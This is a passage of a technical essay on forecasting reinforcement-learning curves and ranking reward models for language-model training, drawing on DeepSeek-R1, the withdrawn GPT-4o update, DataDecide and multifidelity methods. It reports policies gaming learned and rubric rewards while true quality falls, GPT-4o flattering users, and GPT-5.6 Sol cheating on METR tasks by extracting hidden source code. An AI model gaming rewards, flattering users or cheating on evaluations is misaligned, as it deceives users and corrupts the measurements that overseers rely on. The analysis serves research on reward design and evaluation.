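Setting the two formulas equal gives the crossing point:

$$C = \frac{A_1 C_{\text{mid},2} - A_2 C_{\text{mid},1}}{A_2 - A_1} = \frac{0.60 \times 3{,}000 - 0.70 \times 1{,}000}{0.10} = 11{,}000$$

Recipe one scores higher at 5,000 hours, so a developer who compares scores then will pick it and end up nine points worse at 100,000 hours. By fitting both curves, the developer can pick recipe two before it takes the lead, but will know only roughly when that will happen. If each ceiling may be off by 0.02, recipe two could take the lead anywhere from 7,300 to 19,700 hours.

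Khatri and colleagues found that small batches and short responses looked better early in training, but larger batches and longer responses later overtook them. The published coefficients leave out the starting pass rate, R₀, but for any value from 0 to 0.4, the curves for batch sizes 768 and 2,048 cross between 30,000 and 57,000 GPU-hours. At 16,000 GPU-hours, where the one-at-a-time comparisons ended, the smaller batch would still have led by 4 to 17 points.

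Another problem with small batches was that scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training dataset kept rising. So even with an automatic answer checker, the fitted curve describes performance only on the kind of problem the policy trained on.

Curve fitting can't reliably show which recipe has the higher ceiling if the runs stop too early. With R₀ = 0 and B = 1 again, suppose one recipe has a ceiling of 0.60 and a C_mid of 6,000 hours, and another has a ceiling of 0.70 and a C_mid of 7,000 hours. After 1,000 hours their pass rates are 0.086 and 0.088, a difference too small to detect in any realistic test. After 100,000 hours they are 0.57 and 0.65. Early in a run, the pass rate depends almost entirely on the ratio of the ceiling to C_mid (A/C_mid), which is the same for both recipes. The ceiling can be estimated separately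 only once the curve starts to bend.

### Runs that leave the curve

All these forecasts assume that training stays stable. The starting recipe, which resembled GRPO, broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000. In both cases, responses had grown so long that many hit the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable once the limit cut off 10–15% of responses, and that performance didn't recover without intervention. Unlike the pass rate, the share of cut-off responses was an early sign of this instability.

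Instability depended on model size too. Runs with GSPO, another loss function, sometimes diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter policy but not for Scout. However, Scout had fewer truncated responses than the smaller policy and was more stable with ScaleRL.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting on a much more varied collection of runs, including 150 reinforcement learning runs from the repositories of more than 20 laboratories and papers. Forecasters saw the first 20% of each run and predicted the rest. On reward curves, the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison reduced the error by only 13% compared with repeating the last observed value. The best language model, which could also read the run's settings and code, reduced it by 43%. No method reliably identified the runs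 that would fail.

This isn't a direct test of ScaleRL, because its sigmoid isn't among the named curve-fitting methods. Predicting the rest of a run from the first 20% is also much harder than predicting it from the first half, and many of these runs were probably less stable than Khatri and colleagues' best ones. But a study of reward models is more likely to resemble this collection of runs than a carefully tuned run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

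Zhao and colleagues also trained a set of runs with code changes that took effect only after the first 20% of the run. Choosing the run that was ahead at that point identified the better one in 46% of pairs, no better than chance. Two language models given a description of the change ordered all 36 pairs correctly. A flaw in a reward model may similarly have no effect until the policy finds it, so a developer may learn more by inspecting the reward model for exploitable flaws than by looking at the early curve.

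### Tests of the sigmoid in 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent check in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, once on mathematics and once on mathematics and code, and fitted curves to the first 200 steps. They then continued training to step 350, bringing total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps. Besides the sigmoid, they tried a log-linear curve, which rises by the same number of points each time compute doubles and has no ceiling.

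The log-linear and sigmoid curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the mathematics run followed the log-linear curve more closely, while the run with added code levelled off in line with the sigmoid. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and the average score, but less so for coding and planning. A developer could therefore have used either curve to forecast the effect of doubling compute reasonably well. Those 200 steps would have been a poor basis for predicting where the run would end up, because only the sigmoid has a ceiling.

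This is because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. A straight line gives only a height and a slope, which aren't enough to determine the three parameters A, B and C_mid. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used runs that were too short to determine the ceiling, so it fitted a log-linear curve and made no claim about the ceiling.

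Other evidence is mixed. *ReVision3D* (2026), a medical imaging project, tested ten reinforcement learning recipes for 100 steps and retrained the best two for 400, but their early gains did not last. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which used two game environments, argues that no scaling laws hold for arbitrary environments. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* considers these curves most useful for comparing design choices on a given starting model, a more modest use than forecasting a new model's performance.

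### Why the curve fails for learned rewards

If A is above R₀ and B is positive, the sigmoid rises at every value of C, though it can flatten. This is a reasonable assumption with a reliable answer checker, because a higher pass rate means more correct answers. But the assumption can fail with a learned reward model, because quality can peak and then fall, as Gao and colleagues found. Even a sigmoid that fits the proxy score very well may describe only how well the policy has learned to raise that score.

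*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Under this model, if the score has levelled off while bias is still growing, true quality must be falling. The training curve would still look like that of a run that has safely reached its ceiling.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found something very similar in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. A cheap language model judged each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the response met. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one from another developer graded responses to separate test questions. For the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, the score from the stronger judge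 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the cheap judge climbed to 72%.

The fall was steeper on science questions, from a peak of 67.5% around step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Any rising curve fitted to the scores up to the peak would have forecast at least about 67% at step 600, more than 20 points too high. Exploitation may not explain the whole fall, because every late response to these questions hit the length limit and the stronger judge may have marked down unfinished answers. That judge is also a language model, and no human votes support its scores.

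The same experiment shows how reward designs can separate after the peak. Yang and colleagues also trained policies with a reward that ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always raise the reward. On science questions, the best scores under the three rewards were within 2.3 points of one another. By step 600, both policies trained with the modified rewards scored about 53%, seven points above the policy trained with the ordinary reward. The three rewards would have looked nearly interchangeable if the comparison had ended at the peak, much as Malik and colleagues found for their matched reward models when they kept only each run's best checkpoint.

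No published work appears to have fitted ScaleRL's curve to long runs with a learned or rubric reward and then tested the forecast against trusted grades. One obstacle is that developers often stop such runs early. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chat model, released the checkpoint from iteration 29 of its run against a learned reward model. That leaves little of a curve to fit. The run's held-out score also came from a reward model, so the score could keep rising after quality had peaked.

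Gao and colleagues' formula allows for a peak, but short runs can't locate it. To learn how two reward models compare in a long run, a developer would have to train at least one policy past its peak and grade it along the way. The grading costs less than the training. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the one used for training, but testing a policy on 1,000 medical questions every 20 steps for 600 steps takes only about 30,000 gradings.

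## DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o: what happened to learned rewards in large training runs

No published meta-evaluation appears to have compared reward models on a frontier-scale policy, so most evidence from large runs is what developers have chosen to disclose. Two have described problems with learned rewards in some detail. DeepSeek used a preference reward model only in the last few hundred steps of training its reasoning model R1, because it found that longer use could lead the policy to exploit the reward. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered its users.

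### DeepSeek-R1: 10,400 steps with rules, 400 with a reward model

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published a fuller account in *Nature* that September. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO. The base model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

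Guo and colleagues first trained R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each. Programs checked the answers and the format, so the run needed no learned reward model. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, though the article gives no figures for this on reasoning tasks. They add that retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline.

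R1 also had to be helpful and safe, which a program can't check. For helpfulness, the team trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, labelled by the DeepSeek-V3 language model instead of people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses similar overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long answers. They trained a separate safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

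The final reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps and included preference rewards and general chat prompts only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues explain that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. Their evidence is one paragraph and a graph in the supplement, which the expanded preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reproduces. In the graph, the helpfulness model's reward rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls.

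DeepSeek interprets this as reward hacking, but the graph alone doesn't prove it. The reward measures helpfulness and Codeforces measures programming, so a policy could lose some programming ability while its chat responses really improved. Independent grades for the chat responses would have helped separate the two explanations. If those grades had also fallen, reward hacking would be the likely cause.

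The decline matters to a developer under either explanation, and it would not have shown up in a study that graded only chat. Dou and colleagues had found a similar loss of programming ability in their much smaller PPO runs.

The helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as R1, with an added output for the score, so it was presumably about as large. Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxy reward models withstand more optimization. If DeepSeek's interpretation is right, even a reward model of this size didn't remove the problem, possibly because size can't correct biases in the labels, which all came from a single language model.

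### Whether stopping after 400 steps worked

The published scores before and after the final stage look good.

| Test | Before the final stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (precise instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

The Codeforces rating rose over the full 1,700 steps, but the first 1,300 used only rule-based rewards, so a gain in those steps could hide a loss in the last 400.

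The two largest percentage-point gains, on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, also call for some caution. GPT-4 Turbo graded both tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the reward model's training pairs using a prompt in the Arena-Hard format, so part of the gain may reflect the similarity between the reward model's training and the test's grading instructions. Human votes are more independent. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking. This is good evidence that R1 was a strong model, but the votes don't measure how much the last 400 steps contributed.

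DeepSeek-R1, one of the largest openly documented models, was trained with its preference reward for about as long as a model in an academic experiment. If the final stage kept the earlier batch size, its last 400 steps produced about 205,000 responses, some of them graded by rules. Raychev and colleagues' story-writing runs, at about 460 steps with 384 stories each, produced about 177,000. A developer who follows DeepSeek's approach therefore needs to know which reward model is best over a few hundred steps, starting from a policy that has already had extensive reasoning training. Small studies rarely start from such a policy or mix rule-based rewards with learned ones, and these differences may matter more than training length.

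DeepSeek relied more on short exposure to the learned reward than on a KL penalty. In the first reinforcement learning stage, the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Because the penalty then measures distance from a recent policy, it can't keep the model close to its starting point over a long run. Guo and colleagues say that scaling up pure reinforcement learning without a reliable reward is an open challenge.

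### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company published a longer account on May 2.

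OpenAI trains ChatGPT models with several reward signals, each with its own weight (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers.

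Simple arithmetic shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the total reward is (1 − w) times a primary score plus w times a user feedback score, and that a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary score but gains 2 points on feedback. Flattery then changes the total reward by

$$-(1-w) + 2w = 3w - 1$$

which is negative until w exceeds one third. If w starts at 0.2 and each of two changes adds 0.1, either change by itself gives a total of −0.1 for flattery, and training still discourages it. With both changes w is 0.4, flattery earns +0.2, and training encourages it. These numbers are invented, since neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.

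In their meta-evaluations, Malik, Frick and their colleagues trained each policy against one reward model at a time, so their rankings would not help much in predicting what happens when a developer adds a reward model to a mixture of reward signals. A reward model that does poorly alone may be useful at a low weight, and one that does well alone may do harm if it dilutes another signal that suppresses a particular fault.

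### Why the tests before launch missed it

Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, including most of those for behavior. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no evaluation for it in its launch process. It decided to trust the positive user results over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

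The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which partly measured what the new reward signal had trained the model to increase. The people grading OpenAI's model shared the bias. Eisenstein and colleagues had found the equivalent problem with learned reward models, where combining several of them didn't help with mistakes they all made.

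This somewhat weakens the case for human votes as the standard in a meta-evaluation. Votes avoid many of a gold reward model's errors, but a vote on one conversation records only what a person likes at that moment. Flattery may win votes and still leave people worse off. OpenAI concluded that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A reward model study that used Chatbot Arena votes as its only outcome could have the same flaw.

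OpenAI also promised to change its launch process. It said problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. The company was adding sycophancy evaluations, planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before some launches, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision. The accounts came too early to show whether these changes worked.

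The GPT-4o failure was a failure of the whole evaluation process, from the choice of reward signals to the launch decision. It didn't test any one reward model benchmark, and neither account names one. OpenAI also doesn't attribute the failure to a change in model size. The separate tests of each change may well have used the full-sized model, so the case doesn't show that a small-model result failed to hold for a larger model.

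### How later reports describe the choice of reward model

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports that NVIDIA chose its reward model mainly by RewardBench score, although the highest-scoring one didn't necessarily lead to the best policy. The paper attributes this partly to random variation in the training itself. This concerns how well a benchmark predicts policy quality, and doesn't show whether a ranking from small policies holds for larger ones.

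For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA switched to a generative reward model, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters that reasons about two responses before scoring them. As the team trained it with GRPO, its accuracy rose steadily on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on an internal validation set. That is encouraging, but there is reason not to rely on accuracy alone. In an experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the less accurate of two checkpoints from the same training run produced the better policy.

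NVIDIA then used a similar setup in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), where the policy's reward also depended on length adjustments and a bonus for concise answers of high enough quality. Benchmark accuracy measures only the judge. A small study that used the same judge without the length adjustments and bonus would test a different reward.

NVIDIA's most recent report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes a new variant of its judge, trained with a penalty for long reasoning. This made policy training substantially faster. The judge compared each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4 31B, instead of comparing the policy's responses with one another. The reward was the average of scores on several criteria, not a single overall score. NVIDIA checked the policy's improvement on an internal chat benchmark. Average scores can still separate two responses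 that both beat Gemma's, so this design may suit a strong policy better than the win-or-loss reward in *R-Align*.

DeepSeek has moved further from the setup that most meta-evaluations test. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping conventional reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself judges responses using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its responses. DeepSeek claims that this makes the scores highly robust and needs little human annotation, but gives no comparison alongside the claim.

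This design makes offline metrics harder to use. A benchmark score measured before training describes only the judge's initial weights, which change with every update. The policy and the judge may also share blind spots, because they are the same network. This training produces specialist models rather than the released model. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialists, then trains a single student to match their output probabilities on text that the student writes. A developer comparing two judges would have to decide whether to evaluate the specialist or the student, because the judge that produces the better specialist might not produce the better student.

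*GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, and describes the generative ones as more robust to exploitation but noisier. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document them only partially. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a small experiment guided the choice of reward, or whether its result held in the large training run.

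### Two small experiments at DeepSeek

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that before training R1-Zero and R1, the team ran a pilot with a model of about 30 billion parameters, and the promising results gave it the confidence to scale up to 660 billion. The large runs took 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1. The pilot successfully guided training of a model about 22 times larger. But R1-Zero used checkable rewards, which ScaleRL also found fairly predictable in stable runs, and DeepSeek does not describe the pilot as a comparison of reward models. The pilot therefore supports using small runs to test a training recipe, and provides little evidence about using them to rank learned rewards.

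The other experiment tested one part of the reward, the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek added this part because R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. In an ablation on a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek kept it anyway because people find the output easier to read. The ablation used only the small model, so it doesn't show whether R1's coding scores fell by the same amount. DeepSeek had also fine-tuned that small model on data from the R1 pipeline, so the experiment probably came after the main design decision.

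### When the final grade is wrong

Even if a developer could afford to train several frontier policies, it would still have to grade them correctly. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier models, had trouble doing this when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

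| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They matter for reward model research because a grader that missed the cheating would have produced an estimate about 24 times the standard one. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

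Cheating can also reverse the ranking of two reward models. Suppose a policy trained with reward model A solves 40% of tasks honestly and cheats on another 20%, while a policy trained with B solves 45% honestly and cheats on 5%. B leads by 45% to 40% if cheating counts as failure. If the grader misses the cheating, A leads by 60% to 50%. Discarding the cheated attempts also puts A ahead, by 50% to 47%, because it removes more of A's unsolved tasks. A meta-evaluation that uses automatic tests as its gold standard therefore needs someone to inspect the successful attempts, especially when the policies are capable enough to find flaws in the tests.

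### Why these incidents can't give a failure rate

Showing that a small study misled a developer would require ranking at least two reward models in small runs and comparing the same reward models at full scale. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI has published both results. DeepSeek describes what happened with one helpfulness reward model, and OpenAI compares an updated model with its predecessor after several simultaneous changes. Without control runs, the explanations are the developers' own interpretations. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed.

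Developers also choose what to disclose. Users could see that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, so OpenAI had to explain it, but the public might never learn about a reward model that made a policy slightly worse at everything. DeepSeek had a reason to describe reward hacking because it helps justify using rule-based rewards. Developers have little to write about when a small test picks the right reward model and nothing goes wrong.

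The incidents show that serious problems with learned rewards can occur in large models despite extensive testing and experienced teams, but not how often they occur. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. If the withdrawn update was one of them, the failure rate was one in five, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. Even this estimate assumes that the updates were independent and that the other four had no serious faults that OpenAI missed or didn't report.

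## DataDecide and the division of compute between cheap and realistic runs

Developers haven't published matching small-scale and full-scale rankings of reward models, but researchers have compared such rankings for language model pretraining datasets. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes on the same 25 datasets and checked how often the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better large one.

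### One small size ranked 80% of pairs correctly

The 25 datasets include well-known web collections, mixtures of them, and versions with different quality filters. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on each dataset, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours to train. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests. For each pair of datasets, they defined the true winner as the one whose three 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average score.

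The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, and the ranking from 150-million-parameter models was right for about 80% of them. According to the published model sizes and token counts, training one of these small models takes 1.9% of the compute of a large one, so testing all 25 datasets at the small size takes about half the compute of a single large run. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, getting 80% of pairs right corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between small-model and large-model scores.

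Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws. Most fit one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to test accuracy, then extrapolate both to the large model. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size. This is somewhat surprising, because a ranking at one size cannot predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues infer that overtaking was fairly rare, but also report that the measured curves crossed often. Random variation between runs makes it hard to tell which crossings were real.

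The 80% is an average, and some tests were much easier to predict than others. Very small models could rank the datasets on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that did better than trivially were partly trained ones with 1 billion parameters. Tests were predictable when results differed a lot between datasets and little between random seeds. Malik and colleagues' nine matched reward models did poorly on both measures.

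Small models solve so few programming problems that their pass rates hardly distinguish the datasets. DataDecide instead measured the probability that the small models gave to the correct solution, and this predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs on two programming tests. The change did not help on two mathematics tests. Researchers studying reward models could similarly record how strongly judges prefer a response, not just which one wins, though they would have to check that this predicts the final outcome better.

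### Why reward models may be harder to rank

A pretraining dataset doesn't depend on what the model learns, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own training examples, and the reward model's errors influence which ones it generates next. A larger policy or a longer run can produce responses that the reward model never scored in the small run.

Raychev and colleagues also found direct evidence that small tests can mislead, since their two types of judge tied on the smallest policy but were far apart on the largest. A developer should therefore treat 0.81 as an optimistic guess for reward models. The figure also comes from a modest test of scale, in which the large models had only about eight times as many parameters as the small ones and every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter.

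### Three ways to choose among 16 reward models

How much a developer should rely on low-compute runs depends on the correlation r between their results and the true outcome. Suppose there are 16 candidate reward models, and the quality of the policies they would produce at full scale follows a standard normal distribution. A gain of 1 then means a policy one standard deviation better than the average candidate's.

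The best of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. If a developer picks the winner of 16 small-scale runs, its true quality averages 1.77r, where r is the fraction of the advantage that carries over. Suppose the developer instead has enough compute for only four realistic runs, and that these measure true quality perfectly. The best of four randomly chosen candidates averages 1.03, so small-scale runs alone do better only if r exceeds 1.03/1.77, or about 0.58.

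The developer can also combine the two, using cheap runs to choose four candidates and realistic runs to choose among them. The table assumes that a cheap run uses 1 unit of compute and a realistic run uses 100.

| Plan | Cost | Gain at r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 | r = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cheap runs | 16 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| 4 realistic runs | 400 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
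| 16 cheap runs, then the top 4 realistically | 416 | 1.72 | 1.53 | 1.35 | 0.63 |

At r = 0.5, the combined plan uses 4% more compute than the realistic runs alone and yields about 50% more improvement. The four candidates that pass the cheap test are on average 0.60 better than the full group, and picking the best of them adds another 0.93. So a cheap test is well worth using as a filter even if it is too weak to choose the winner.

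The cheap plan saves less compute once the production run is counted. If the realistic runs are full-sized, the winning policy is already the finished product, while a developer who used only cheap runs still needs 100 units of compute for the final run. The three plans then use 116, 400 and 416 units in total.

Suppose the developer had another 100 units to spend. At r = 0.5, a fifth realistic run would raise the combined plan's gain from 1.53 to 1.59, while cheap runs for 100 more candidates would raise it from 1.53 to about 2.0. But the developer would first have to build those 100 reward models, and they would have to vary as much as the first 16.

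### Noisy realistic runs and misleading cheap ones

Repeating a realistic run with a different seed gives a different result, so the next table adds random error to each realistic run. The error is in the same units as the gains, and r stays at 0.5.

| Standard deviation of the error | 16 cheap runs | 4 realistic runs | Both | r above which cheap runs beat realistic ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 0.58 |
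| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.41 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 0.41 |

The last row may be closest to a choice among good reward models, where run-to-run differences can be as large as the differences between candidates. There, 16 cheap runs beat four realistic ones that used 25 times as much compute. The developer would also overestimate the gain from the realistic runs. The best of the four would show an average gain of 1.46, twice the real gain, because it would win partly by luck.

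A negative r is more harmful. At −0.3, the candidate that scores best in the cheap runs is worse than a random pick, and using those runs as a filter lowers the gain from 1.03 to 0.63. The realistic runs limit the loss but can't recover good candidates that the filter removed. Negative correlations do occur, for instance between benchmark and PPO scores among Malik and colleagues' uncorrupted reward models.

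Range restriction also lowers r on a shortlist of good reward models, which makes realistic runs relatively more valuable. But the choice of model matters less in absolute terms, because one standard deviation on a shortlist may be only a fraction of a point. If so, the choice may not justify 400 units at all.

### Successive halving

In the combined plan, every candidate gets either a short test or a full one. Successive halving instead increases training in stages. It trains all candidates briefly, drops the worse half, trains the others for longer, and repeats until one is left. Each round gets the same share of the budget. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used it to choose training settings for machine learning models, and often reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than standard methods.

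With 16 reward models and a budget of 6,400 training steps, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Reward models | Extra steps for each | Total steps for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 700 |
| 4 | 2 | 800 | 1,500 |

Training all 16 runs for 1,500 steps each would take 24,000 steps, nearly four times the 6,400 that successive halving uses. Splitting those 6,400 steps equally would stop every run at step 400. Successive halving also needs only 30 gradings here, which helps if people do the grading.

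The method works only if early rankings persist. A reward model that ranks ninth at step 100 is eliminated, even if it would have ranked first at step 1,500. Jamieson and Talwalkar state when this risk disappears. They assume that each candidate's score eventually settles at a final value. An early comparison of two candidates is sure to give the right order once each score has come within a certain distance of its final value and stays there. That distance is half the gap between the two final values. If two policies would end at 60 and 58 points, each must already be within 1 point of its final score.

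Nobody knows beforehand when that happens, because the theory doesn't give the speed at which the scores settle. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that a developer can therefore never verify that the chosen candidate is the best. Their guarantee holds only if the budget is large enough, and the budget needed depends on these unknown speeds.

Learned rewards fit the assumption poorly because quality can peak and then fall. A developer can define the final value as the quality at the last planned step, but a run might not come near that value until close to the end. Training curves that cross late have the same effect. Successive halving is safer if the first round is longer and the developer continues a few eliminated runs as a check. It saves compute only by cutting training short, since a developer can resume a paused run but can't turn a small policy into a large one.

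### Estimating an average effect

Sometimes a developer wants to know how much a change helps on average, rather than which reward model to pick. For example, they might want to know whether adding a preference dataset to reward model training improves the resulting policies across many base models. Each "run" is then a matched pair, one with the dataset and one without, and the result is the difference between the two.

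Engineers face the same problem when they have an accurate but slow simulation and a fast but crude one. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization*, describe how to combine the two. The developer does n realistic runs, does cheap versions of the same n, and then adds more cheap runs until there are m. The estimate is

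$$\bar{y}_{\text{real},\,n} + \alpha\,\big(\bar{y}_{\text{cheap},\,m} - \bar{y}_{\text{cheap},\,n}\big), \qquad \alpha = r\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{real}}}{\sigma_{\text{cheap}}}$$

where each ȳ is an average over the stated number of runs and each σ the standard deviation of one kind of run. If the n base models happened to be lucky ones, their cheap results will be higher than the cheap average over all m, and the second term corrects for this. The cheap runs can be wrong by a constant without biasing the estimate, because the constant cancels.

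The variance of the estimate is

$$\sigma_{\text{real}}^2\left(\frac{1-r^2}{n} + \frac{r^2}{m}\right)$$

More realistic runs shrink the first part and more cheap runs the second. As *Recursive rounding of sample size estimation for multi-fidelity Monte Carlo* (2026) explains, the best division makes the last unit of money equally useful in both places. If w is the cost of a realistic run divided by the cost of a cheap one, this gives

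$$\frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}\;w}$$

With r = 0.9 and w = 100, the ratio is √(4.26 × 100), or about 21 cheap runs per realistic run. 1,000 units of compute are enough for ten realistic runs alone, or for eight realistic runs and 200 cheap ones. The mixture's estimate has 28% of the variance of the estimate from ten realistic runs, so it is as precise as one from about 36 realistic runs.

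The benefit depends heavily on r. At r = 0.5, the best mixture still has 84% of the variance, and below about 0.2 the cheap runs aren't worth running. A dependable negative correlation is as useful here as a positive one, because α becomes negative and reverses the correction. When choosing a winner, the developer benefits from a negative correlation only by knowing about it and picking the candidates that did badly in the cheap runs.

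Frontier runs use so much compute that the formula may give less than one. With a budget of 110 units, it gives 0.9 realistic runs. *A Multifidelity Monte Carlo Method for Realistic Computational Budgets* (Gruber, Gunzburger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best solution in that case is to do exactly one realistic run and use the rest of the budget for cheap runs. But the developer can't estimate r from one realistic run, so they would have to get it from another source.

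### Why r itself costs realistic runs

All these plans need a value for r, and developers can measure it only by training against the same reward models in both cheap and realistic runs. *Extensions to Multifidelity Monte Carlo Methods for Simulations of Chaotic Systems* (2021) notes that this information is hard to get when the accurate model takes a lot of compute. Suppose a developer measures a correlation of 0.9 across six reward models. The 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.99, and across that range the formula recommends anywhere from 3 to 67 cheap runs per realistic run.

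Dividing the budget in the wrong ratio does only moderate harm. If r is really 0.5 and the developer divides the budget as if it were 0.9, the variance is 92% of what realistic runs alone would give, compared with 84% for the best division. A wrong α does more harm. If the developer also sets α to 0.9 in the correction, and the standard deviations are equal, the variance rises to 110%, which is worse than spending the whole budget on realistic runs.

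Engineers usually estimate r from a small pilot sample and accept a less than ideal division of compute. *Multifidelity linear regression for scientific machine learning from scarce data* (2024) reports that this has still reduced compute by orders of magnitude in several applications, and that cheap models with correlations as low as 0.38 have helped. A single cheap model needs a much higher correlation to save that much. With a correlation of 0.38, it reduces the variance by only 7% when a realistic run takes 100 times as much compute as a cheap one, and by 14% even if the cheap runs take no compute.

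Noise in the realistic runs also lowers the measured correlation. If the random error is as large as the true differences between reward models, a cheap test with a true correlation of 0.8 will show a correlation of only about 0.57. A developer who sees a low correlation therefore has to repeat at least one realistic run to tell whether the cheap test is bad or the realistic runs are noisy.

### Which realistic runs to do

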